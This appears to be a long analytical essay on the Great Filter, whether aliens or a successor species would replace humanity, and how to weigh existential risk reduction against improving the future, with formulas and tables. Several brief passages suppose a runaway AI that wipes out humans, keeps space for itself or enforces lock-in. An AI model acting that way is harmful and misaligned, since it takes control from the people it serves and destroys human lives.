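Whether enough time remains for a second civilisation to arise depends on how hard it is for evolution to turn an ordinary animal into one with science and technology. The physicist Brandon Carter introduced the idea of a "hard step" in 1983, and *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007) defines it as an essential step that is "against the odds within the allowed time". If the last stretch of our own evolution included a hard step, a second civilisation would probably not arise in time.

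Suppose that evolution, starting from the animals that outlived us, has the same chance of producing a technological species in every year. If the average wait is *a* billion years, the chance of success in the time left is

$$P = 1 - e^{-1.1/a}$$

An average wait of 480 million years gives a 90% chance, 5 billion years gives 20%, and 50 billion years gives 2%.

We can learn only a little about *a* from the history of life. Vertebrates came onto land about 375 million years ago. If the average wait were 20 million years, the chance of our taking that long to appear would have been less than one in 100 million, so the average must be longer. With an average of 480 million years, the chance would have been about 46%. But because of observation selection, the record doesn't rule out an average of 50 billion years. Someone who accepts the self-indication assumption would favour 480 million years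 over 50 billion, because more planets would then contain observers like us.

Scientists disagree about whether there were any hard steps. Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2025), in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, propose that there were none, and that humans appeared when they did because the Earth's environment took so long to become suitable. If so, a successor would have a good chance, since the environment is already suitable. *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions* defends the older model, partly because it gives the simplest explanation of why we see no other intelligent life. The absence of other intelligent life is a reason to think that some step between dead matter and us was hard, but not that the last steps were. If the hard steps were the origins of life and of complex cells, most disasters would leave complex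 cells alive, and evolution would not have to repeat those steps.

Evolution sometimes repeats itself. A Big Think article based on an interview with Ord describes how sea turtles evolved jaws for eating seagrass several times, after earlier seagrass-eaters in the same area had died out. But each time, the new seagrass-eaters evolved from other sea turtles. A disease that killed only humans would leave chimpanzees as a similar starting point for a species like ours. If a disaster killed every large animal, much more evolution would be needed to produce one.

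William MacAskill argues in *What We Owe the Future* (2022) that our extinction would be an enormous loss even if another technological species were 90% likely to replace us, because there would still be a 10% chance that none ever did. On Bostrom's conservative estimate of 10^16 future lives, a 10% chance of losing them all is an expected loss of 10^15 lives, or more than 100,000 for every person alive today.

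The delay itself would be a smaller loss. The expansion of the universe is carrying distant galaxies out of reach, and Lukas Finnveden calculates that a civilisation setting out 10 billion years from now could reach only about 15% of the volume that we could. At that rate, a delay of 100 million years would reduce the reachable volume by about 2%. But the successor would have to survive its own nuclear age, and it might have to industrialise with less coal and oil than we had.

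### Civilisations that expand

Successors from elsewhere would have to cross space to reach what we left. Hanson and colleagues model "grabby" civilisations, which expand at a steady speed, visibly change the space they take, and stop only when they meet another grabby civilisation. In the model, no civilisation like ours can arise inside their territory. Quiet civilisations stay small, die early or leave no visible mark.

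The model has three unknowns, and Hanson and colleagues estimate each from something we can observe:

- The chance that a grabby civilisation has appeared by a given time rises as a power of that time, and the power reflects the number of hard steps. From the timing of events on Earth they take 6 as a middle estimate and 3 to 12 as plausible.
- The rate at which grabby civilisations appear comes from our own date. If we might become one within about ten million years, the present is a fair sample of when they start.
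- Their speed comes from the empty sky. Slow expanders would look large in our sky long before they arrived, and we see none, so grabby civilisations are probably fast.

The model also offers an explanation of why we appeared so early. Small stars can burn for trillions of years, and if planets around them can support life, nearly all advanced life should appear long after today. Hanson and colleagues suggest that grabby civilisations set a deadline, because no other advanced life can evolve once they have filled the universe.

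"If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare" estimates that fast-expanding "grabby" civilisations already control 40–50% of the universe, and that we could meet one in 200 million to 2 billion years. If that is right, our part of space won't stay empty for long by cosmic standards, whatever happens to us.

Tristan Cook's *Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model* (2022) rebuilt the model and found that the conclusion depends on how we reason about our own existence. The self-indication assumption makes it almost certain that many grabby civilisations lie in our future. The self-sampling assumption, which Cook says Hanson and colleagues used implicitly, gives about 85% confidence that there are none. That result reverses if planets around long-lived stars can support advanced life, and nobody knows whether they can.

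Expanding civilisations may also be hard to see. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) argues that the silent sky is evidence against civilisations that transform whole galaxies but does not rule out a quiet spread of machines. That would allow for more successors than the silence suggests, though it would not show whether the machines had lives worth living.

### The 84% estimate

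Maxime Riché's 2025 series of forum posts turns the fifth comfort into two hypotheses. In *Longtermist implications of aliens Space-Faring Civilizations*, the first is that other civilisations would eventually take most of the resources that ours would have taken. The second is that they would produce about as much value from those resources as ours would have.

For the first hypothesis, Riché's best guess is that others would recover at least 84% of our share. The number comes from Cook's model, which calculates how much space a civilisation from Earth would take in each possible world, and how much of that space would otherwise have stayed empty. Riché averaged the empty part over all these worlds by measuring areas on one of Cook's graphs and got about 16%, which leaves 84% for others. The same method applied to an earlier and more cautious estimate by Finnveden gives 64%.

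These averages give extra weight to worlds that contain many copies of us. The reason comes from evidential decision theory, which judges an act by what it would be evidence for. In a universe big enough to contain exact copies of us, our choice is also evidence of what every copy chooses, so the theory counts the results of all those choices together.

A simplified example shows how much this matters. Suppose that two worlds are equally likely:

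- In the empty world there is one civilisation like ours, which could take 100 galaxies that nobody else would ever reach.
- In the crowded world there are 1,000 exact copies of our civilisation, far apart. Each could take 10 galaxies, and if it died out, others would take nine of them.

Causal decision theory counts only what our own civilisation would bring about. On average, we would take 55 galaxies and others would recover 4.5 of them, or about 8%. Evidential decision theory adds up the galaxies taken by all the copies. They would take 100 galaxies in the empty world and 10,000 in the crowded one, and others would recover 9,000 of the 10,100, or about 89%. Both calculations use the same facts, and the results differ only because the theories give different weight to the crowded world.

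So the 84% isn't a forecast of what will happen to our part of space. Riché accepts that without evidential reasoning the first hypothesis is mostly wrong, and puts the recovered share below 50% on Cook's model and below 1% on Finnveden's. The many philosophers who accept causal decision theory have little reason to take comfort from the 84%.

The estimate also assumes the total view in population ethics. In Cook's calculations, someone who accepts the same kind of decision theory but cares about average welfare should act as if there are probably no other expanding civilisations ahead. Cook adds that the universe may be infinite, which would make it hard to compare any two outcomes by adding up welfare.

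Two smaller corrections apply to the 84% estimate. Some stars would burn out before anyone arrived to use their resources, which Riché guesses would lower it to about 79%. The estimate also leaves out a possible successor species on Earth, which would raise it.

### How much of the loss remains

Let *s* be the share of our resources that others would recover, and *u* the value they would get from each unit compared with what we would have got. If our own future would have been good, the part of the loss that remains is

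$$1 - s \times u$$

If other civilisations recover 84% of what ours would have used and use it equally well, 16% of the loss remains. If they use it only half as well, 58% remains.

| Share that others recover | Equally good use | 90% as good | Half as good | Worth nothing | Half as bad as ours is good |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 84% | 16% | 24% | 58% | 100% | 142% |
| 64% | 36% | 42% | 68% | 100% | 132% |
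| 1% | 99% | 99% | 99.5% | 100% | 100.5% |

Even the smallest figure in the table is large in absolute terms, since 16% of 10^16 lives is nearly 200,000 lives for each person alive today. The last column covers aliens who would fill space with something harmful, which would make our extinction worse than if nobody replaced us.

MacAskill has considered more optimistic numbers than any of these. In a 2023 comment quoted in *Longtermist implications of aliens Space-Faring Civilizations*, he suggests that one could reasonably put both the chance of a successor species on Earth and the chance that aliens would settle our part of space at 90%. If the two chances are independent and either successor would do as well as us, only 1% of the loss remains. The reasoning is sound, but nobody can check the two guesses behind it.

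The sum also depends on what kills us. *Alien colonization of Earth's impact on the relative importance of reducing different existential risks* points out that a pandemic would leave our part of space open to other civilisations, while a runaway AI would probably keep it for itself. The same tendency to expand makes such an AI a poor candidate for the Great Filter. If the AI's civilisation were worth nothing and it held all the space we would have held, *s* would be zero and the whole loss would remain. One reply to the post objects that an AI catastrophe might not involve a single expanding agent, in which case other civilisations could still settle the space.

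### Whether others would use it as well

For the second hypothesis, Riché starts from the premise that we have no information that sets humanity apart from other civilisations, so we should expect it to be typical. *The convergent path to the stars* argues that expanding civilisations will have more in common than we might think. To expand, a species must beat the others on its planet, and within it some regions, countries and companies must pull ahead of the rest. Any species that manages this has probably learned to cooperate, trade and punish cheats. Riché guesses that other civilisations would get 95–99% as much value from the same resources, and uses 90% to be cautious, but acknowledges that the post doesn't review the arguments against similarity.

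The main weakness of this argument is that cooperation and trade are useful for almost any purpose. The unconscious economy Bostrom imagines could be excellent at both. Similar pressures might therefore give civilisations similar abilities and institutions without making their futures similarly good, just as different kinds of civilisation might survive a nuclear age.

Other writers disagree about whether humans are better or worse than average. Brian Tomasik, who writes about reducing suffering, thinks our replacements could be more compassionate than us if they were like bonobos and less if they were like chimpanzees. On balance he finds it plausible that they would be less compassionate, because we value compassion highly and a random species probably values something else more. Anthony DiGiovanni notes that humans have gradually extended moral concern to strangers and some animals, but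 have also committed genocides and built factory farms. None of this is strong evidence, because ours is the only civilisation we have observed.

If goodness depends on the values of whoever is judging, we have a further reason to prefer a human future. Jan Brauner and Friederike Grosse-Holz argue that what we would want after careful reflection probably depends on human culture and the human brain, so our descendants are more likely than aliens to create it. Suppose a future is valuable only if its makers hold certain values, and our descendants have a 50% chance of keeping them while a typical alien civilisation has a 10% chance of holding them. Then *u* is 0.2, and 83% of the loss remains even if others recover 84% of the resources. Someone who thinks there are moral truths that any thoughtful civilisation would discover should put *u* much closer to 1.

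Others could also fully make up for the loss of our future. If they would use the resources 19% better than we would, 84% of the resources would be enough. That 19% difference is tiny compared with our uncertainty about *u*, which could be anywhere from well below zero to well above 1.

### A stronger filter leaves fewer successors

A successor has to pass the same future filter as we do. Suppose 1,000 civilisations near enough to replace us reach our stage. If each has a one in ten chance of expanding, about 100 will. If the chance is one in 100, the most it could be if a tenth of Hanson's filter is still ahead, about ten will. If it is one in a million, the chance that any of them will expand is only one in 1,000.

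The fifth comfort is therefore strongest when the filter ahead is weak, which is when we are least likely to need it. The same is true of a successor on Earth. If a new technological species is 90% likely to evolve after us and has the same 1% chance as us of getting through the filter, it adds only about 0.9 percentage points to our own 1%. The chance that Earth ever produces an expanding civilisation is still under 2%.

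Even with a strong filter, there can be many successors if civilisations like ours are common enough. We can infer from the empty sky a limit on how many have expanded near us, but not how many tried. In the world that best fits the self-indication assumption in Cook's simulations, only about 2.5% of civilisations like ours expand, yet about 7,000 do so in every region the size of the observable universe. Cook's total utilitarian would instead bet on a world where about 90% of civilisations like ours expand, and so would act as if the future filter hardly existed.

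Hanson and colleagues show that we are unlikely to have both neighbours and good prospects. We should expect even one other quiet civilisation to have ever been active in our galaxy only if the chance that a quiet civilisation becomes grabby is below about one in 10,000. For us to expect one to be active now, that chance would have to be below about one in ten million. Both figures assume that quiet civilisations last a million years on average.

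If the filter is mostly behind us, there may be no other civilisations to replace us. Sandberg and colleagues put the chance that we are alone in the observable universe at 38% or more. In a reply to MacAskill's comment, Ord says he thinks it more likely than not that we are alone in the part of the universe we could ever affect. Suppose there is a 40% chance that we are alone, and that otherwise others would take everything and use it as well as we would. Then, on causal decision theory, the expected loss is still 40% of what it would be if nobody could replace us.

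In *Ranking explanations of the Fermi paradox*, Tomasik says it is very plausible that the filter is early. If it is, he thinks our choices would matter a great deal, perhaps enough to outweigh the theories about observers that count against an early filter.

### What no successor can restore

The formula for the remaining loss leaves out the people who die. An extinction today would kill about 8.3 billion people, and no later civilisation could give them back the rest of their lives. On a person-affecting view, other civilisations wouldn't make up for any of that loss, however well they did. The philosopher Walter Glannon holds that after our extinction the world would be neither good nor bad for anyone, because no people would be left. Someone who agrees with him wouldn't think we needed a successor, but couldn't count one as compensation for the deaths either.

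Other losses concern humanity's own projects. Knutzen (2023) examines the idea that extinction would be regrettable because our species would leave important work unfinished. Counting the welfare of later beings would miss this loss. Whether another civilisation could finish the work depends on what it is. Aliens might prove every theorem we left unproved, but they couldn't make amends for what people have done to one another.

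## What the filter means for reducing existential risk

Hanson argued in 1998 that the more of the Great Filter we still face, the more carefully we should try to avoid disaster. The silent sky matters here because other evidence about doom is poor. In *Beware Future Filters*, Hanson gives little weight to most forecasts of particular dooms because they rest on vague intuitions. Under a more solid approach, war and pandemics are the disasters most likely to kill half of humanity, but the odds that anything kills everybody are much lower. That approach alone would make us feel fairly safe, but Hanson calculates that if a tenth of the filter is still ahead, we have at best a 1% chance of getting through it.

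But greater danger is a reason for greater effort only if effort helps, and a large future filter is itself evidence that it doesn't.

### Plans that other civilisations must have tried

*Future Filter Fatalism* (2012), a short blog post by Carl Shulman, explains the problem with a story from the philosophers Allan Gibbard and William Harper. A man meets Death in Damascus and flees to Aleppo, where Death finds him the next day. Death had already allowed for his flight and made their appointment in Aleppo.

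If nearly all civilisations at our stage fail, then whatever they commonly do to save themselves must fail too. So if a civilisation like ours adopts a plan for avoiding the filter, that is strong evidence that the plan won't work.

Let *q* be the share of civilisations at our stage that get through the filter, *a* the share that adopt a given plan, and *w* the chance that a civilisation with the plan gets through. Civilisations that adopt the plan and get through make up *a* × *w* of those at our stage. This can't be more than *q*, so *w* is at most *q*/*a*. The table gives this upper limit on *w*.

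| Civilisations that get through | Half adopt the plan | One in ten adopt it | One in 1,000 adopt it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 2% | 10% | No limit |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.02% | 0.1% | 10% |
| 1 in a million | 0.0002% | 0.001% | 0.1% |

Fatalism is reasonable in the bottom row. In the top row, which matches Hanson's example, a plan that one civilisation in ten adopts could still give its adopters a 10% chance of surviving, which would be well worth having.

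Shulman allows two exceptions. A plan might be possible only through some fluke in our history, so that hardly anyone else could have tried it. Or a plan might improve our chances while leaving us almost certain to fail. Knowing about the Great Filter doesn't count as a fluke, since any civilisation with telescopes can notice that the sky is empty. Underground shelters, which Hanson has recommended, seem just as easy to think of.

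The argument also assumes that many civilisations have reached our stage. If we are the first in the observable universe, nobody else has tried our plans, so there are no earlier failures to learn from. And because the filter blocks expansion, it is not evidence against plans that keep people alive on their own planet.

Fatalism is less of a threat in practice because most people are unsure where the filter lies. Suppose it is equally likely to be behind us or ahead of us, and our chance of survival is 80% if it is behind us and one in a million if it is ahead. Work that raised the 80% to 82% would improve our overall chance by one percentage point. The same work could add almost nothing if the filter is ahead. The main reason to do it would then be the possibility that Hanson's warning is mistaken.

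### Whether a late filter is bad news

One reply to Hanson's "Very Bad News" is that a late filter is not bad news. In one thought experiment, a being who predicts your choices perfectly is going to toss a coin and destroy humanity if it lands heads. You can have the coin tossed in one minute or in five years, and five years is obviously the better choice.

Suppose that the being tossed the coin a million years ago, after predicting whether you would press a certain button today. On tails, it did nothing. On heads, it destroyed the Earth at once if it predicted that you wouldn't press, and otherwise it set a device to destroy the Earth just after you press. According to the reply, you should press the button, because if you are someone who would press it, the Earth gets a million years of history even on heads. Most of us would refuse, since we already know that the Earth is still here. According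 to the reply, a universe with a late filter contains more life than one with an equally strong early filter, and we dislike late filters only because we think about our own prospects.

Critics in the discussion accepted much of this but didn't find it consoling. Someone who has already passed the early steps has reason to be discouraged if the hardest are still to come. Another objection was that the button is misleading, because nothing we do now can strengthen or weaken a filter in our past.

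The reply bears more directly on fatalism in its practical advice, which is to choose as if we were deciding for every civilisation in exactly our position. In the first of the two earlier cases, ten civilisations at our stage each have a one in ten chance of becoming visible. In the second, 10^16 civilisations each have a chance of one in 10^16. If all of them adopt a measure that raises each one's chance by a tenth of its current value, the expected number of visible civilisations rises by 0.1 in both cases. The larger number of civilisations exactly offsets each one's smaller chance, so a late filter is no reason to do less.

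The reply suggests that the late case should count for more, because it contains more copies of us. That doesn't follow if we care only about how many civilisations expand, though the late case does have far more people alive now who might be saved. The reasoning also depends on adding up the results of every copy's choice, as Riché's estimate does. Someone who thinks only about what our own civilisation can achieve is left with Shulman's argument.

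### Why high risk need not make safety more valuable

It seems natural that the more danger we are in, the more valuable it is to reduce it. Ord's simple model, which the philosopher David Thorstad uses in *High risk, low reward*, shows that this is often false. In that model, where each century is worth *v* and carries a risk *r* of extinction, the expected value of the future is a sum over the centuries we might survive:

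$$V = v\left[(1-r) + (1-r)^2 + (1-r)^3 + \dots\right] = \frac{v(1-r)}{r}$$

Now suppose we cut this century's risk by a fraction *f* and leave later centuries alone. Every term in the sum contains the chance of surviving this century, which rises from 1 − *r* to 1 − *r* + *fr*. The whole sum therefore grows by a fraction *fr*/(1 − *r*), and the gain is

$$\frac{v(1-r)}{r} \times \frac{fr}{1-r} = fv$$

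Halving the risk for one century adds the same value whether the risk is high or low, if the risk then returns to its original level. Halving a 20% risk raises the value of the future from 4 centuries to 4.5, and halving a 2% risk raises it from 49 to 49.5. The gain is the same because a higher risk leaves more risk to remove but less of a future to save.

Cutting the risk by one percentage point is worth less when the risk is higher. It is worth half a century when the risk is 2% and a twentieth of a century when it is 20%. No reduction in this century's risk can be worth more than *v*, the value of one century. An action that cut the risk by a trillionth of its current level would be worth a trillionth of a century, or about a hundredth of a life if 10 billion people live in each century.

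This seems to contradict Bostrom's claim that reducing existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least a hundred million lives. Thorstad (2023) explains in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* that Bostrom's figure concerns the risk over the whole billion years (ten million centuries) that the Earth might remain habitable. For humanity to have even a one in 100 million chance of lasting that long, the risk per century would have to be about two in a million. So a change that looks tiny requires an enormous reduction in danger, mostly in centuries that we can hardly influence.

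Thorstad also recalculates a 2017 estimate by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie. They estimated the benefit of spending $250 billion on biosecurity if it cut the risk of biological extinction by 1% of its size. Their calculation ignored other ways humanity might end. The table uses one of their three estimates of the biological risk.

| Assumption | Cost of saving a year of life |
|---|---|
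| No other risks, as in the original | $31 to $1,600 |
| Total risk of 1% per century | $30 to $1,500 |
| Total risk of 20% per century | $12,500 to $625,000 |
| Total risk of 20%, and the spending helps only this century | $60,000 to $3.1 million |

The best global health charities save a year of life for roughly $100. The comparison is unfavourable to biosecurity, partly because the table uses the lowest of the three estimates of biological risk. But someone who puts the total risk at 20% can't use the original figure.

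If later centuries are more valuable than ours, the case for safety is stronger, though by less than one might hope. If each century's value grows in proportion to the number of centuries from now, cutting a 20% risk by a tenth is worth half as much as the present century. If value grows with the square of that number, the same cut is worth 4.5 present centuries, and cutting a risk of only 0.02% by a tenth is worth about five million.

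### A temporary period of danger

The case for safety becomes much stronger if the danger is temporary. Sagan called our age a "time of perils", which a species survives if it learns to control its technology. In Thorstad's version, the risk is *r* for *N* centuries and then falls for good to a much lower level. A cut in this century's risk now raises the chance of reaching a long, safe future. With *r* at 20%, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth the following number of centuries:

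| Risk per century afterwards | 2 centuries of danger | 5 centuries | 10 centuries | 20 centuries | 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 8.3 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 82 | 26.9 | 3 | 0.1 |

Without the later safety, every figure would be 0.1. Thorstad compares two people who each have a 20% chance of dying every day. One will be safe after the weekend and should do almost anything to survive until Monday. The other faces that risk for a whole year and will almost certainly die whatever they do, so it makes more sense for them to enjoy the time left.

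Selection can look like a time of perils, because average risk falls even if no civilisation becomes safer. Suppose there is an even chance that our risk is 20% in every century or 0.1% in every century. The average is about 10% now. If we survive ten more centuries, we will probably have been the safe kind all along, and the average will have fallen to about 2%. Yet cutting this century's risk by a tenth is still worth only a tenth of a century, because that is its value in both cases. Preventing a catastrophe is worth more if the same civilisation becomes safer over time, but not merely because survivors tend to be safer, which is all that selection by catastrophe guarantees.

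Sagan and Ord expect humanity to become safer by growing wiser, but Thorstad thinks they give too little detail. Ord hopes that humanity as a whole will acquire virtues such as unity and patience. A united world would take more care, because a country with 5% of the world's people now has a reason to count only 5% of the harm. But counting all the harm could make existential risk at most twenty times as important to that country, and cutting the risk from 20% to 0.1% would be a 200-fold reduction. Voters would probably reject a government that was much more patient than they were.

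Thorstad's favourite argument for a time of perils comes from Leopold Aschenbrenner, who adapted an idea from environmental economics. Countries often pollute more as they grow, until they become rich enough to care more about clean air than about extra goods. Aschenbrenner's model treats existential risk the same way. As people get richer, they gain less from each additional purchase and more from protecting their lives, so they should spend a growing share of their income on safety. Under a range of assumptions, the risk rises and then falls towards zero.

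In this model the danger comes from consumption, whereas people who fear engineered pandemics or AI think it comes from technology. Technology also produces the safety measures, and these can be dangerous themselves. For example, equipment for deflecting asteroids could steer one towards the Earth. Aschenbrenner's result assumes that society spends the ideal amount on safety, but each country would rather leave the cost to others.

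Settling other planets is the other popular solution. Thorstad (2022) argues in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* that it mostly protects against natural disasters, such as asteroids, which can't easily strike two planets at once. Ord puts the natural risk this century at 1 in 10,000 and the total existential risk at 1 in 6, so removing the natural risk would barely change the total.

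Thorstad sets aside the argument that advanced AI might end the danger by letting a single authority manage every risk. This is a large omission, because many people who expect a time of perils expect it to end this way.

### Preventing extinction or improving what survives

So far we have held *v* fixed and asked only how many centuries we get. In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) argues that we could gain more by improving the centuries themselves. He compares "surviving", the chance that we avoid a near-total loss of value this century, with "flourishing", the expected value of the future if we do. He measures flourishing against the best feasible future, one that would happen only if things went exceptionally well.

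MacAskill's illustration puts survival at 80% and the value of a surviving future at 10% of the best. The expected value of the future is then 8% of the best. Guaranteeing survival would raise it to 10%, a gain of 2 percentage points. Leaving the risk alone but making every surviving future as good as possible would raise it to 80%, a gain of 72 points and 36 times as much. In general, with survival *S* and flourishing *F*, the ratio is

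$$\frac{S(1-F)}{F(1-S)}$$

| Survival | Flourishing | Gain from guaranteed survival | Gain from the best future | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10% | 2 points | 72 points | 36 |
| 95% | 5% | 0.25 points | 90.25 points | 361 |
| 99% | 1% | 0.01 points | 98.01 points | 9,801 |
| 50% | 50% | 25 points | 25 points | 1 |
| 1% | 10% | 9.9 points | 0.9 points | 1/11 |

MacAskill gives the first three ratios. The last row uses Hanson's 1% as our chance of survival, which makes the gain from survival eleven times as large as the gain from flourishing. But if civilisations stay at home rather than die out, and most of the possible value lies in space, then survival is high and flourishing is low, as in the first rows.

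The ratio compares what we would gain by solving each problem completely, which nobody can do. But raising flourishing from just 10% to 12.5% would be worth as much as removing all the risk of extinction. MacAskill adds Trammell's point that the worlds we save from catastrophe may be worse than average. He also argues that people neglect flourishing because its failures are harder to notice, since a future could be wonderful by today's standards and still fall far short of what was possible. But he thinks progress on flourishing is harder, so he claims only that it is in the same range of priority as survival.

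The 10% for flourishing is the most doubtful number. Somebody who values a future in proportion to the resources it uses well will think a happy civilisation confined to the solar system has wasted almost all of its potential. Common sense suggests such a civilisation would already be most of the way to the best possible future. On that view, flourishing might be 80% or 90%, and survival would usually be the larger problem.

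### When reducing existential risk makes the future worse

Bostrom proposed a rule, Maxipok, that people who want to do the most good should maximise the chance of an "OK outcome", meaning one without an existential catastrophe. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) argues against this rule. In its main example, terrorists could use biological weapons to kill everybody. A strong world government would reduce this risk from 1% to zero, but it would also permanently increase control over citizens and reduce the variety of cultures, which would make the future 5% less valuable.

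Taking the value of the future without that government as 1, the expected value is 0.99 without it and 0.95 with it. The rule favours the government anyway. The paper splits such a change into two parts:

$$\Delta EV = (P_x - P_b)K_b + P_x(K_x - K_b)$$

Here *P* is the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe, *K* is the value of the future if we avoid it, *x* is the action, and *b* is what happens without it. In the example, the first part is +0.01 and the second is −0.05. Oppressive civilisations, which are as likely as free ones to survive catastrophe, have made a more extreme version of this trade-off.

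Maxipok would be a safe rule if every future were either excellent or nearly worthless, because there would be no futures in between to improve. One defence of this view is that any reasonably good civilisation will eventually work out what is best and do it. *Beyond Existential Risk* answers that a dictator who lived for ever might never find out what was right, or might not care. People might also deliberately avoid arguments that could change their minds.

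Another defence is that value has an upper limit, so most decent futures get close to it. But suffering doesn't seem to have a similar limit. If a happy solar system is close to the best possible future, while a universe full of misery would be about 10^22 times worse than one miserable solar system, then even a tiny chance of that universe would make our survival bad in expectation. This would give the fourth comfort more support than defenders of Maxipok want.

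The last defence is that the best use of resources is thousands of times better than any ordinary one, so anything short of the best is close to worthless. The paper takes no position on this, but notes that different groups may divide up space, and that some might use their share well while others don't. The future could then have any value from almost nothing to the maximum, and a slightly larger share for the better groups would be a real improvement.

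A supporter of Maxipok could still say that extinction is permanent and that the effects of everything else fade. The paper replies that civilisation could also enter "lock-in", a state it is very unlikely ever to leave. AI systems that could copy themselves exactly might enforce a constitution indefinitely, and groups that settled distant stars might be able to defend them against anyone. The paper considers lock-in this century at least as likely as extinction. If so, even a dictatorship that would otherwise be temporary matters, since the dictator might be in power when lock-in happens.

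### What people would actually do

In March 2025, the Effective Altruism Forum held an *Existential Choices Debate Week* on whether additional work should go into preventing extinction or improving the futures in which we survive. People kept asking what they could do to improve those futures. One post, *but is increasing the value of futures tractable?*, argues that biosecurity and AI safety offer clear ways to intervene, whereas the future as a whole does not. Most measures would help in some possible futures and do harm in others, and we are unlikely to know which are more probable.

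*Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests* (Tremlett, 2025) begins with the point that far more people want to prevent extinction than want to steer the distant future, so work on extinction has more allies but is less neglected. MacAskill agreed, and illustrated the demand for preventing extinction with the $10 million that the US government uses as the value of saving one American life. At that value, Americans should be willing to pay over a trillion dollars to avoid a 0.1% chance that everyone in the country dies. Other participants doubted that a figure meant for decisions such as road safety was much use for judging extinction risk. MacAskill didn't expect anyone to spend such sums, but thought more money would come as the dangers became obvious, while hardly anyone would pay to ensure that we use other solar systems well.

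MacAskill therefore thinks a problem's neglect matters more than its difficulty. He once doubted that anybody could do much about AI takeover, when there were almost no organisations to work for or fund, and says he was proved wrong. His experience is a fair reason to investigate neglected problems but a weaker reason to expect success, because we are less likely to remember the causes that seemed hopeless and turned out to be.

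Tyler John, another participant, more cynically described attempts to improve the distant future as long-term power grabs by people with particular values. Powerful people already compete for control, so the field may be less neglected than it looks. John thought this was a reason to favour changes that shift power only in the distant future, because few people compete for that. Such changes would still take decisions away from people who might disagree with them.

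The philosopher Andreas Mogensen raised the problem that extinction lasts for ever, while new values and institutions may fade unless something locks them in. MacAskill said that lock-in this century was quite a bit more likely than extinction. Mogensen's first reaction was that extinction was at least as likely, though he hadn't thought about it much. Such estimates are hard to compare, partly because people mean different things by extinction. Fin Moorhouse, who wrote parts of *Better Futures* with MacAskill, put the chance that all intelligent life from Earth dies out this century well below 1%, because he counts an AI that outlives us as a survivor. MacAskill put the chance that we pass the point of no return for such an extinction at perhaps 1% to 5%. Greg Colbourn, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, thought there was about a 90% chance that AI would wipe out the biosphere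 by default, and didn't think the AI would matter morally.

Person-affecting views can also change the ranking, surprisingly in favour of improving the future over preventing extinction. Michael St Jules doesn't think it good to create happy people, but wants those who will exist to do well. On this view, preventing extinction would save the billions of people alive today, but improving the future might help vastly more if others prevent extinction. MacAskill objected that almost anything we do changes which people are born, so we can't benefit particular future people. St Jules answered that some person-affecting views allow us to prefer a happier population to a less happy one, even if the individuals differ.

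The choice between preventing extinction and improving the future if we survive is often less stark than the debate made it. Owen Cotton-Barratt noted in the forum's *Discussion Thread* that much of the work people do affects both. An AI that killed every human might still leave a civilisation of machines, so he sees most work on AI risk as work on how good the surviving future will be.

### Disasters that leave survivors

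Most nuclear wars and pandemics would leave survivors, and the usual argument for treating them as less important than extinction is that humanity would recover. *Is Existential Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?* (Alexandrie and Eden, 2023) tests this argument against economists' models of how many children people have.

Their method avoids estimating any risks. Suppose that governments care only about people alive now and already spend sensibly on each danger, so that the last dollar does equal good wherever it goes. A disaster that kills half of us destroys half as many current lives as extinction. The last dollar spent on it must therefore reduce its probability by twice as much. Someone who also cares about future people can then rank the dangers by one number:

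$$\text{long-term value ratio} = \frac{\text{share of present and future lives lost}}{\text{share of current lives lost}}$$

For extinction the ratio is 1, since both shares are 100%. If a war killed half of humanity but numbers recovered so quickly that only 1% of all future lives were lost, the ratio would be 0.02. If the population instead stayed at half of what it would otherwise have been, the ratio would be 1 again, and preventing the war would be as good a use of money as preventing extinction.

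Recovery depends on why people have children:

- If social norms decide the size of families, survivors have as many children as they would have had anyway. The population may grow, but it never makes up the loss, and the ratio is 1.
- If food and land limit the population, as Thomas Malthus believed in 1798, survivors have more of both and raise more children until numbers return to the old limit. The ratio is below 1, and Parfit's view of extinction is on firm ground.
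- In the model of Gary Becker and Robert Barro, survivors earn higher wages because labour is scarce, as happened after the Black Death. They can afford more children, but time away from work costs them more. In Alexandrie and Eden's calibration, the second effect wins after any disaster that kills more than about 13% of people. The ratio peaks at nearly 2.4 for one that kills about 35%, which implies a loss of over 80% of all future lives.

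Few economists think Malthus's model fits modern countries, where richer people usually have fewer children. In a summary of the work, Alexandrie adds that even Malthus's model doesn't predict recovery if the disaster destroys land, machines and people in equal proportion, because survivors would be no richer than before and so would have no reason to raise larger families. A nuclear war that ruined farmland along with cities would come closer to this than a pandemic would.

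Alexandrie and Eden also describe an unusual alternative to preventing extinction. Saving a life with bed nets costs about $5,000, and giving the survivor an average person's share of the world's capital costs another $40,000. In their model, doing both enlarges the population permanently, and with 10^24 future lives at stake, $100 would add about 275 billion lives. They warn against taking this figure literally. It holds only if one model of family decisions remains true for as long as humanity lasts, and nobody should believe that about a theory based on a few generations. The same doubt applies to the ratio of 2.4, but less to the simpler finding that none of these models makes recovery automatic.

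The ranking has its own weakness, because nobody can buy protection against only one size of disaster. Money for vaccines reduces the risk of mild, severe and fatal pandemics together, so its true ratio is an average over all of them. Averaging blurs the difference between preventing extinction and preventing smaller disasters, but it doesn't show which is better.

Low birth rates would change the comparison more. Thorstad reports a projection by Mike Geruso and Dean Spears in which fertility settles at 1.66 children per woman and only 20 to 30 billion more people are ever born. Extinction would then lose a few times as many lives as there are people today, a tiny fraction of Bostrom's 10^16. The toll of a war that killed billions would be within a factor of ten or so of that loss.

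### Collapsing more than once

Even if the population recovered fully, people would be back at the stage where they could destroy themselves again. One family of models represents this as a set of states, such as bare survival, farming, industry, a time of perils and settlement of other stars, with a fixed probability of moving from each state to each other one. Researchers use these models to estimate how likely a civilisation is ever to settle other stars, however many times it collapses first.

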